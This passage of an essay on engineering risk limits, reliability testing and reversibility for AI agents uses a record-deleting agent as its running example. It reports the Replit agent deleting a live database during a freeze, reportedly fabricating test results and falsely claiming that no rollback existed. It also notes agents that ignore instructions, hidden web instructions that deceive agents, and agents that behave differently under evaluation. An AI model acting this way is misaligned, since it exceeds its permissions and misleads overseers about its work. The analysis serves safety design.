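British safety law adds the limit that the military matrix lacks. Employers must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it saves.

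The approval rule from the previous section has no such bias. Under that rule, the company would not use the reviewer who catches only 30% of the expensive wrong deletions, because each review costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $1.50. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the company would have to pay up to $4.50 for the same review. The factor of three is only an illustration, as the law sets no fixed number.

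Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, combined this principle with fixed limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It distinguishes three regions of risk:

- Broadly acceptable: an individual's risk of death is below about 1 in a million per year, and further measures are usually unnecessary.
- Tolerable: the risk is higher, but people accept it for the sake of the benefits, provided that it is as low as reasonably practicable.
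- Unacceptable: the risk of death is above about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

In the unacceptable region, the benefits do not justify the risk, except in extraordinary circumstances. The operator has to reduce the risk or stop the activity. This rule is the closest engineering precedent for prohibiting an AI system from taking an action. The prohibition is conditional, because the operator may resume the activity once the risk has fallen far enough.

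The HSE limits apply to a person over a year, so they have to be converted to compare them with the error probability of a single action. If a robot lifts a heavy load over the same worker 2,000 times a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year allows a fatal error in at most 1 of 2 million lifts. The worker faces other dangers too, so the robot's fatal error rate would have to be even lower.

### Interlocks

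An interlock prevents a dangerous action while a certain condition holds. For example, a microwave oven cannot run with its door open because the door switch cuts the power. The user does not need training or have to remember to do anything for this to work.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied largely on software for safety, whereas its predecessor had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam in dangerous configurations. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. It also reports that the older machine's software contained a related fault, which had blown fuses but injured no one because the hardware stopped the beam.

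The Department of Defense ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with design changes at the top and instructions to people at the bottom. The right-hand column applies the ranking to the agent that deletes customer records.

| Measure, most effective first | Example for the deletion agent |
|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | The agent can move records to an archive but has no means of deleting them |
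| Change the design to make accidents rarer or less severe | The agent can delete only records that have been inactive for five years |
| Add a feature that interrupts the accident | The database refuses to delete any record with an unpaid invoice |
| Add a warning device | Staff receive an alert when deletions rise sharply |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | The prompt tells the agent to be careful |

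For catastrophic or critical hazards, the standard advises against relying only on the measures in the last row. It also states that no amount of training or warning can eliminate the possibility of an accident. An instruction in a prompt belongs in that row, and Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her emails despite one. For software agents, the strongest interlock is usually to withhold the permission an action requires. If the gym's booking system had checked who owned each reservation, the assistant could not have cancelled another member's place.

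Optional guidance in an appendix to the standard rates software defects by how many barriers remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is High if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain. The guidance counts a human action as equal to an interlock, which is fair only if the person reliably notices the problem and has time to act.

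### How many clean trials are enough?

When a company can't rely on barriers alone, it needs evidence that the error probability *p* is low enough. The most direct evidence is a long run of error-free trials. A short derivation gives the run lengths that Lonkar calculated.

1. If each trial goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small.
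2. To be 95% confident, the company rules out every *p* for which such a clean run would have had a chance of less than 5%.
3. The borderline case is e<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3.
4. The upper bound on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* independent trials without an error, its error rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs roughly 47,000 trials in total. If the company fixes the error, it can't count the earlier clean trials, because the repaired system is a different one.

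Good systems can also fail this test by bad luck. A system whose true error probability is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the permitted maximum, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials.

The table applies the rule to the limits of IEC 61508 and to the aviation limit.

| Requirement | Clean trials needed, rarely used function | Clean operating time needed, continuous function |
|---|---|---|
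| IEC 61508, level 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | – | 340,000 years |

A company can shorten these times by running several copies of a system at once, but 1,000 copies would still need 340 years to reach the aviation limit. The deletion agent can be tested much faster because it makes 10,000 decisions a day. Three days of error-free deletions would show that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, and checking them all at 2 dollars each would cost 60,000 dollars. The robot that lifts loads over a worker would need 6 million error-free lifts, which would take 3,000 years at its normal pace. Testing becomes less practical as actions become rarer and their errors more harmful.

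### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Two 1993 papers turned this problem into a general argument about software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. On a standard statistical model of such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. To be 99% confident that it will run for another 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without failure.

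Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence, such as a careful development process, experience with similar programs or a mathematical proof, could make up for the limits of testing. They concluded that each adds some confidence, but none justifies claiming one failure in a billion hours when testing can only demonstrate lower reliability. A proof, for instance, shows only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong.

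Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* also argues that the failure rates of redundant programs can be multiplied only if the programs fail independently. In that case, two programs that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million. Experiments with separately written programs had already contradicted the assumption of independence. Measuring how often the programs fail together takes about as many tests as measuring the reliability of the whole system directly.

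Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, which weakens part of the argument as it applies to agents that work only with data. If 10,000 copies of an agent each completed one simulated action a minute, they would reach 3 billion trials in about seven months. But someone still has to check whether each action was right, and the simulation has to include the situations in which the agent would fail.

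### What current AI measurements can show

AI benchmarks mostly measure a different range of reliability from the tests used in safety-critical industries. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take to do it. It then reports a model's time horizons, which are the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

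METR's time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In late 2025, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, later revised to 5 hours 20 minutes, and at 27 minutes for 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. Extending that curve from the two original estimates gives a horizon of about 7 seconds for 99% success and about an eighth of a second for 99.9%. These extrapolated figures are unrealistic, because METR has little data at such success rates and no useful task takes an eighth of a second. They still show that a time horizon of several hours is almost no help in judging whether an agent meets a limit of 1 error in 1,000.

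A model that completed all 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set could still fail on up to 1.3% of similar tasks, by the rule of three. For a rarely used function, that bound would meet level 1 of IEC 61508 but not level 2.

METR's results also measure failed tasks rather than harmful actions, so they can't be read as values of *p* for a particular kind of action. An agent that gives up on a programming problem usually damages nothing, while the gym assistant harmed a stranger as it made progress on its task.

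### When past trials stop being representative

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the trials. Three things can make this assumption false for an AI agent, even if it passed every trial.

Providers regularly replace their models, and a clean record for the old version doesn't prove anything about the new one, though the new one may well be better. If a provider updates its model every 60 days, a company whose agent performs 100 actions a day collects 6,000 trials of each version, so it can never show an error probability below about 1 in 2,000. The company could avoid this problem by staying on one version for as long as the provider offers it.

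The inputs may change too, and small differences can matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites experiments in which models looked for security flaws in code. Renaming parts of the code changed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four, although neither should have made a difference. Another model's score on a well-known test fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicate and mislabelled examples. These results are from older models, but they illustrate how misleading a test can be when its examples differ from real work. The deletion agent's test results could be misleading in the same way if the company buys a competitor whose records use another date format.

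Attackers are a more serious difficulty because they choose the inputs. Suppose one web page in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction that always deceives the agent. In 30,000 random trials, the agent has a 74% chance of never encountering such a page. Once attackers discover that the instruction works, they can put it on as many pages as they like. The clean trials show only how rare the instruction was during testing.

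Another problem with trials is that agents may behave differently while they are being evaluated, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A company can reduce this risk by collecting evidence from live work. If a person must approve each deletion for the first few weeks and records the mistakes, the company can estimate *p* from real cases without letting the errors through.

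### Letting limits and checks carry part of the burden

An agent does not necessarily have to be ultra-reliable before it can do anything important. In an industrial plant, the equipment that normally controls a process can be complicated and imperfect, as long as a simpler safety function shuts the process down in time. Engineers then have to prove much less about the control equipment.

The deletion agent shows how much testing this can save. The company wants fewer than 1 in 100,000 deletions to be wrong, and showing that directly would take 300,000 trials without an error. Instead, it checks one day's 10,000 deletions and finds ten errors, which puts *p* below about 1 in 590 with 95% confidence. It then builds a separate rule that blocks deletions of customers with recent payments or open contracts, and tests it on 600 wrong deletions. If the rule blocks all of them, it misses fewer than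 1 in 200, with the same confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives a limit of about 1 wrong deletion in 118,000. The company has examined 10,600 cases instead of 300,000, although its confidence that both bounds hold may be as low as 90%.

The multiplication is valid only if the rule catches the agent's own errors as reliably as it caught the 600 test cases. If the rule and the agent rely on the same wrong date field, the rule may catch nothing. AI models with similar training data also tend to miss the same errors, so Ghanem recommends measuring whether two components fail together rather than assuming that they don't. Conventional programs and formal proofs can independently check for the kinds of error they cover, but they can't detect that the company has specified the wrong thing.

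A good check can make even a fairly unreliable system useful. Ghanem describes the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems had to work without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. That success rate would be far too low for a machine whose every output took effect immediately, but it is much less of a problem when a separate test can reject a bad patch before anyone installs it.

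Limits can also cap the damage, so that the exact error probability matters less. The FAA exempts certain single brake failures from its general safety analysis because another rule ensures that they can at most double the stopping distance. For escape equipment such as evacuation slides, it considers the probabilities impossible to determine because evacuations vary so much. It accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A company can cap the damage from its agent by making it stop after 200 deletions until someone has inspected a sample. One undetected fault can then cost at most 1 million dollars before the next inspection, even if every deletion is wrong. This cap doesn't help if a single action can be catastrophic.

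### Attempts to apply the standards to AI

The older standards were cautious about AI or did not address it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Green, a speaker at a defence industry event, pointed out that MIL-STD-882E gives no guidance on AI or machine learning. The Pentagon has a separate safety guide for unmanned systems. *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, which announced the guide's update, mentions an assessment of AI and autonomous capabilities.

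Two more recent documents are meant to fill this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first with existing safety standards, the second does not fully fit those standards but can be handled with additional methods, and the third has no known set of methods that is sufficient. A general-purpose language model that chooses its own actions seems closest to the third class, while a small, fixed model with a narrow task may belong in one of the others. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the car industry's safety approach to cover AI components in road vehicles, with requirements for training data and for monitoring after release. Neither document includes a way to calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate for a language model.

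Based on the present evidence, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks, as the agency also advises individuals. They add that agents should never have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including abolishing processes that have little value.

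## Why does an irreversible error count for more than its price?

The approval rule gives more weight to a wrong deletion that the company can no longer reverse only because its error cost *L* is higher. *L* covers the damage from the error, but an irreversible action also takes away the company's chance to change its decision once it knows more.

Arrow and Fisher made this argument about the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry made it the same year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that someone could clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but nobody knows yet what the forest is worth, because its species may contain valuable genetic information. An owner who preserves the forest now can still clear it later, but cannot undo the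 clearing.

In the OECD's example, preserving the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Clearing it after the wait is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits can choose the better option in each case. Quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of the two immediate commitments, clearing the forest now or preserving it forever.

### A worked case

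Suppose an AI agent can delete an old archive, which would gain the company 10 units. There is a 10% chance that the company will need the archive, in which case deleting it causes a loss of 80. The company will know in a week whether it needs the archive, and waiting until then costs 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the archive forever | – | 0 |
| Delete now, with no way back | 10 − 0.1 × 80 | 2 |
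| Wait a week, then delete only if nobody needs it | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Delete now, and undo it for 5 if someone needs it | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

Comparing only the first two rows favours deleting, because 2 is more than 0. But waiting is worth 8, which is 6 more than irreversible deletion, and this difference is the quasi-option value. If the company can undo the deletion for 5, giving up the gain when it does so, deleting now is best.

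In the symbols of the approval rule, the advantage of waiting over irreversible deletion is

*p*(*L* − *B*) − *w*.

The formula subtracts *B* from *L* because an irreversible deletion brings the gain of 10 even when it is wrong. In this case the company should wait if waiting costs less than 7. If it can undo the deletion at price *u*, it should act now when *pu* is less than *w*, which here means when *u* is below 10.

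Waiting helps only if the company learns something. If the week reveals a share *s* of the cases in which the archive is needed, the advantage of waiting falls to *sp*(*L* − *B*) − *w*, or 7*s* − 1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the week reveals more than one in seven of those cases. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* reaches the same practical conclusion, that if an action seems good and the downsides of delay outweigh the value of what one expects to learn, one should probably act now.

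Asking a person is another way to learn. The head of the records department may already know whether anyone needs the archive, so asking today could provide the same information as waiting a week. The reviewer's catch rate then replaces *s*, and the review cost replaces *w*.

Few studies have measured how much this value matters in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues, which found that it justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica but mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as pricing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD also cites a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake. In that survey, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount people were willing to pay. These results differ too much from each other, and the settings differ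 too much from software, to suggest a standard surcharge for irreversible actions by AI agents.

### Four grades of reversibility

In the worked case, an action can be undone either at little cost or not at all, but most real actions lie between the two. The OECD points out that a forest may regrow on cleared land and look just like the first, though its ecology will differ. We can sort an AI agent's actions into four grades by what it takes to undo them.

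| Grade | What undoing takes | Example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact undo | Running the operation backwards | Moving a file back to its old folder | Whatever happened while the file was missing |
| Restoration from a copy | A usable copy from before the error | Recovering a database from a backup | The loss of later changes |
| Compensation | A new action that makes up for the harm | Refunding a customer for a cancelled trip | The missed trip |
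| No remedy | Nothing that anyone can do | Showing a patient's diagnosis to an employer | The full harm |

An action's grade depends on its setting. For example, data erased by the same delete command can be restored only if a recent backup exists. The grade also depends on who tries to undo the action. The gym assistant could not put the other customer back on the waiting list, but the gym's own staff may have been able to.

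Once someone has read a message or learned a secret, nobody can take it back. The owner of a secret can sometimes limit further harm by making it useless, as when a company replaces a leaked password within minutes. A patient whose diagnosis has leaked can't do this, because the diagnosis stays the same.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, measure irreversibility on a continuous scale instead of in grades. They call a decision irreversible if reversing it has a large expected cost, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that spreads by itself. This definition avoids arguments about whether anything is completely reversible, since no one can change the fact that an action happened, but they do not say how large the cost must be.

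Irreversibility is also a poor measure of how much harm an action does. Sending a customer a thank-you note is as irreversible as leaking a contract. If a company required approval for every irreversible action, its staff would spend much of their time approving harmless emails. An action's irreversibility grade is useful only together with the size of the possible loss.

### The Replit deletion

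In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, a software-building platform, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

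According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the platform's checkpoints (saved earlier states) had made the recovery possible and that the agent had hallucinated when it said otherwise.

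The deletion was therefore reversible all along, but as Vanlightly notes, Lemkin benefited from this only because he ignored the agent's advice. A user who believed the agent might have rebuilt the database by hand or given up. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly assumes a backup exists may delete data it would otherwise have left alone. A company should therefore establish an action's grade by test-restoring from its backups, since an agent's statement about what it can undo can be wrong.

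Recovery through Replit's rollback also erases any good work done after the checkpoint along with the error, because it restores an earlier copy. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback affects the "entire development environment", including the user's own edits and the conversation with the AI.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Replit also made the agent search the company's documentation so that it would give users more accurate information about recovery. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it keeps an agent working on a new version away from the live data.

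### Making actions reversible

Engineers can often move an action to a better grade before any agent takes it. Four methods are common:

- Staging: the agent works on a copy, and a person or a separate check transfers the result to the live system.
- Delayed commit: the system accepts an action but carries it out only after a set time, during which someone can cancel it. Some email programs hold every message for a few seconds for this reason.
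- Snapshots: the system saves its state before the agent acts, so that staff can return to it.
- Soft deletion: the system hides a record and marks it as deleted, but erases it only later.

The companies that IT Brew interviewed have several ways to undo an agent's errors. Rubrik, a security company, released a "rewind" function in August 2025 that relies on snapshots of files, databases and configurations. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, set up an agent that updates a cleaning company's job records and might overwrite a good one. A second agent now collects new records in a temporary buffer, and an employee can undo a change if it appears to have overwritten a record.

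Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical steps, such as updating a database, to a conventional script that the agent can call. The script performs known steps, keeps a log and writes an "undo file", which records either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

In the archive case, a cheap way to undo the deletion raises the expected value from 2 to 8.5 if the company would otherwise delete the archive at once. If it would otherwise wait a week, the undo adds only 0.5, so the company should pay no more than that for it. If the company wants to free up storage, hiding the archive for a week before erasing it has no advantage over waiting, because soft deletion frees no space until the final erasure.

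All these methods work only on systems the company controls. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's "four walls of control" are harder to undo. A snapshot can restore the company's records of a payment, but it does not bring the money back. Restoring a database does not delete a copy that someone has already downloaded, and returning a robot's software to an earlier state does not repair an object the robot broke.

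Undo methods can also fail inside the company. An agent that can delete both the live data and the snapshots can make a recoverable error permanent, so the snapshots need separate permissions. Restoring a snapshot also erases any changes other people have made to the database since it was taken. Backups and soft-deleted records eventually expire, so they help only if someone notices the error before then.

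### An irreversibility budget and whether its scores add up

An agent can also do irreversible damage through many small steps, each of which someone has allowed. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military AI agents to prevent this:

1. Each tool call receives a score between 0 and 1. A database query that only reads data scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1.
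2. The agent adds up the scores of the calls it has made.
3. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue.

The agent must also show its planned calls and their projected scores, so an operator can intervene earlier. In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight drones watch a river crossing. Each has a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25, which is less than the 40 the drones could use separately.

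Sahoo adapts the idea from safe exploration, an older topic in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. García and Fernández surveyed research on safe reinforcement learning in 2015. A simulated robot that falls down the stairs can start again, but a real one may break. A constrained Markov decision process can limit such damage by having the system maximise its reward while keeping an accumulated cost below a limit. Sahoo notes that agents with tools have an open-ended set of actions and no predetermined course, which makes it harder to assign scores in advance.

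Using a budget assumes that the scores can meaningfully be added. With a budget of 5, fifty actions that score 0.1 have the same total as five weapons authorisations. On its own, the budget would stop an armed drone only after the fifth authorisation. Sahoo's wider framework would limit the drone to reversible actions once less than 60% of its budget remained, but only after the third authorisation. A single wrong authorisation could be catastrophic. Actions with the highest score therefore need a separate rule, such as requiring approval however much of the budget is left.

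Adding up scores can also give a total that is too low or too high. Suppose a database has one backup. The data survives if an agent deletes only one of the two copies, so each deletion might score 0.1 by itself. Deleting both destroys the data for good, yet uses only 0.2 of the budget. The total is too high if an agent publishes the same secret on two websites, because each publication scores 1 but the second adds little harm.

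The sum is correct if each score measures the additional irreversible loss that an action causes, given everything that has already happened. In the backup example, the first deletion then scores 0 and the second scores the full loss. A fixed score for each tool doesn't work here, because the score depends on what is still recoverable, which the system has to check before each action. Fixed budgets work better for quantities that add up, such as money paid out or records deleted.

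### Can expected value account for irreversibility?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that expected-value reasoning fails for irreversible actions. Li's examples are computer tasks such as executing a large trade or committing a patient to chemotherapy. In Li's view, optimisation works while errors are recoverable but is the wrong approach when their cost is unlimited and permanent. Li also argues that a system that maximises expected value commits too early because it treats each decision as a single calculation.

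The second criticism is right about a calculation with only two options, deleting the archive or keeping it forever. Li cites Arrow and Fisher and the economists Dixit and Pindyck in support, but their work points to a different remedy. In the OECD's account of the Arrow–Fisher argument, the decision rule "is still based on expected values". The 8 units for waiting and the 2 units for deleting now are both expected values. Dixit and Pindyck, whom the OECD quotes, likewise treat the lost option as a cost that belongs in the calculation. A one-off calculation leaves out the later choice and the information that will be available by then. A model that includes both already gives irreversibility its proper weight.

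Ruinous losses are a harder case. Suppose someone can repeatedly stake all their money on a bet that has a 50% chance of tripling it and a 50% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises the expected amount by 50%, so after ten bets it is about 58 times the original, but the chance of having any money left is 1 in 1,024. The calculation is correct, yet almost everyone who keeps betting on that basis ends up with nothing and cannot bet again.

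Part of the problem comes from setting *L* too low. Suppose an action earns a company 20,000 dollars but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankrupting it. Bankruptcy would cost the company its assets of 10 million dollars and future profits worth 50 million dollars. The expected loss is therefore 60,000 dollars, and the company should not take the action. If it counts only its assets, it calculates an expected loss of 10,000 dollars and the action looks worthwhile.

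A company can also apply the separate limit on very large losses to bankruptcy. If it accepts a 1% chance of bankruptcy over ten years and takes 1,000 actions a year that could bankrupt it, each action may carry a risk of at most about one in a million. By the rule of three, the company would need 3 million trials without a bankrupting error to show that an agent meets this limit.

The calculation fails when a loss *L* has no finite value, because *pL* is then infinite for every error probability *p* above zero. A risk of one in a billion comes out no better than a risk of one in two. Li's first criticism is justified in this case, and a limit on probability or a ban has to replace the calculation.

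Not knowing the exact probabilities matters less when little is lost by waiting. Suppose the company knows only that the chance of needing the archive is between 1% and 30%. At 1%, deleting now is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 8.9. At 30%, deleting now is worth −14 and waiting is worth 6. By waiting, the company gives up at most 0.3 and may save up to 20, so it can decide without knowing the exact probability. The OECD adds that waiting may also reveal more about the probabilities, but it leaves open how widely the method applies to problems of this kind.

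Shu and Wei propose that AI systems should have no authority of their own over irreversible decisions. They argue that society can then keep control without proving that an AI system is always correct. This proposal does not require them to reject expected value. Since people may still authorise such decisions, it seems to call for approval rather than prohibition.

Quasi-option value is a reason to wait until the company knows whether it needs the archive, but it is not enough to justify requiring a person. Once the company knows, the deletion is worth the same whether a person or an agent carries it out. Requiring a person makes sense if that person knows something the agent does not, or if nobody can show that the agent is reliable enough.

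### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Li also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people should give disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. This advice is hard to follow if every option could lead to a catastrophe. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delaying emissions cuts avoids unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming, so a sound model has to include both.

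The archive may have the same problem. Suppose it contains personal data, and each week there is a 1% chance that an intruder copies it, at a loss of 200. Waiting then costs 2 more, so its expected value falls from 8 to 6, which is still better than deleting now. If that chance rises above 3%, the company should delete the archive at once, even though it may need it later.

For some actions, waiting for approval is the main danger. Take a security agent that detects signs of ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for them. The numbers are again invented:

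- One alarm in five is real.
- Disconnecting the server costs 2,000 dollars in lost work, and staff can reconnect it later.
- A person needs half an hour to answer, and in half of the real attacks the program destroys data worth 100,000 dollars in that time.

Disconnecting the server at once costs 2,000 dollars per alarm. Waiting costs 10,400 dollars per alarm on average, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Of that, 10,000 is for destroyed data and 400 is for disconnecting the server in the real attacks. Disconnecting at once is cheaper as long as more than about 4% of the alarms are real.

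In this case irreversibility favors letting the agent act on its own, because its action can be undone and the result of waiting cannot. A rule that treats inaction as the safe default would lead to the wrong choice. Whoever sets up an approval step should therefore also decide what happens if nobody answers in time. The better default is usually the option that is easier to undo.

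## What changes when an error is noticed late?

If deleted data can be recovered for 30 days, a company can undo a wrong deletion only if someone notices it in that time. When errors are noticed late, more of them accumulate before anyone stops the agent, and the oldest can no longer be undone.

Suppose a fault causes the agent to delete ten records by mistake every day. If staff discover it after 7 days, they must restore 70 records at 50 dollars each, which costs 3,500 dollars. If they discover it after 45 days, there are 450 wrong deletions. Staff can still restore the latest 300 for 15,000 dollars, but the oldest 150 cost 5,000 dollars each.

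| Fault discovered after | Restorable errors | Permanent errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70 | 0 | $3,500 |
| 30 days | 300 | 0 | $15,000 |
| 31 days | 300 | 10 | $65,000 |
| 45 days | 300 | 150 | $765,000 |
| 90 days | 300 | 600 | $3,015,000 |

If deleted records could always be restored, 450 errors would cost 22,500 dollars. The other 742,500 dollars of the loss at 45 days arises because the recovery window has closed. Each day of delay costs 500 dollars up to day 30 and 50,000 dollars after that. Finding the fault ten days sooner therefore saves 5,000 dollars if it is found on day 10 instead of day 20, but 500,000 dollars if it is found on day 35 instead of day 45.

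These figures apply only if staff can tell which deletions were wrong. If they had to check all 70,000 deletions from the first week at 2 dollars each, the search would cost 140,000 dollars, forty times as much as the restoration. A log of the agent's reason for each deletion can narrow the search, for example to records with a misread date.

### How engineers treat hidden failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process can fail and rate each one. The car industry long scored each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it). Engineers multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and usually dealt with the highest-scoring failures first.

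Multiplying the scores is misleading because they are ordinal, meaning they only rank failures. A detection score of 8 is worse than a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A safety hazard with a severity of 9, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 7 gets 126 points, the same as a minor annoyance with scores of 3, 7 and 6.

In 2019 two industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, replaced the product of the scores with a table in their joint FMEA handbook. The table assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low action priority and gives severity the most weight. The safety hazard in the example gets a high priority and the annoyance a low one. If better checks lower the hazard's detection score from 7 to 4, its priority falls from high to low, although the failure is as severe and frequent as before.

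The detection score measures how likely a check is to find a failure but not how soon, which is an important omission for an AI agent. A quarterly audit that catches every wrong deletion would deserve a good score, yet it would find many of them after the 30 days had passed.

IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, takes time into account. A shut-off valve that has jammed open looks like a working one until someone tests it or the plant needs it. Let λ be the rate of such undetected failures and *T* the time between tests. A jam is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so it lasts *T*/2 on average before the next test reveals it. The average probability that the valve fails when the plant needs it is therefore about

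λ*T*/2.

If the valve jams once in 100 years on average and staff test it every four years, this probability is 1 in 50, which is within the limit for safety integrity level 1. Testing the same valve yearly lowers the probability to 1 in 200, within the limit for level 2, and monthly tests lower it to 1 in 2,400, within the limit for level 3. The standard also has design requirements, so frequent testing alone is not enough to reach a level. The approximation holds if λ*T* is small, the test finds every jam and staff repair the valve quickly.

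The same formula applies to the safeguards around an AI agent. Suppose the company relies on a rule that blocks deletions of customers with open contracts, and about once a year a change to the database silently disables it. If staff test the rule once a month, it is disabled about 4% of the time. If a script tests it every day by trying to delete a dummy customer with an open contract, the figure falls to about 0.14%.

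### Knight Capital and Robodebt

The total harm from a continuing fault is the rate of harm multiplied by the time until someone stops it. Two well-documented failures of automated systems, neither involving a language model, became disasters even though their rates of harm and delays were very different.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares, lost over 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who did not copy new software to one of eight servers. An old program on that server kept sending orders to the market after it had bought or sold the shares that customers wanted, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying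 the findings.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails identifying the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before the losses began.

Senior staff noticed the problem when the market opened, because large positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the trading. According to the SEC, Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff searched for the cause while the orders continued, and one attempted repair made things worse by removing the correct software from the other seven servers.

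Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits in Australia. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then received benefits for the other half while earning nothing, would be assigned an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight and so appear to have hidden income while on benefits. If they couldn't prove otherwise, the system raised a debt.

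The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found that between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

| | Knight Capital | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Over $460 million in trading losses | At least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts |
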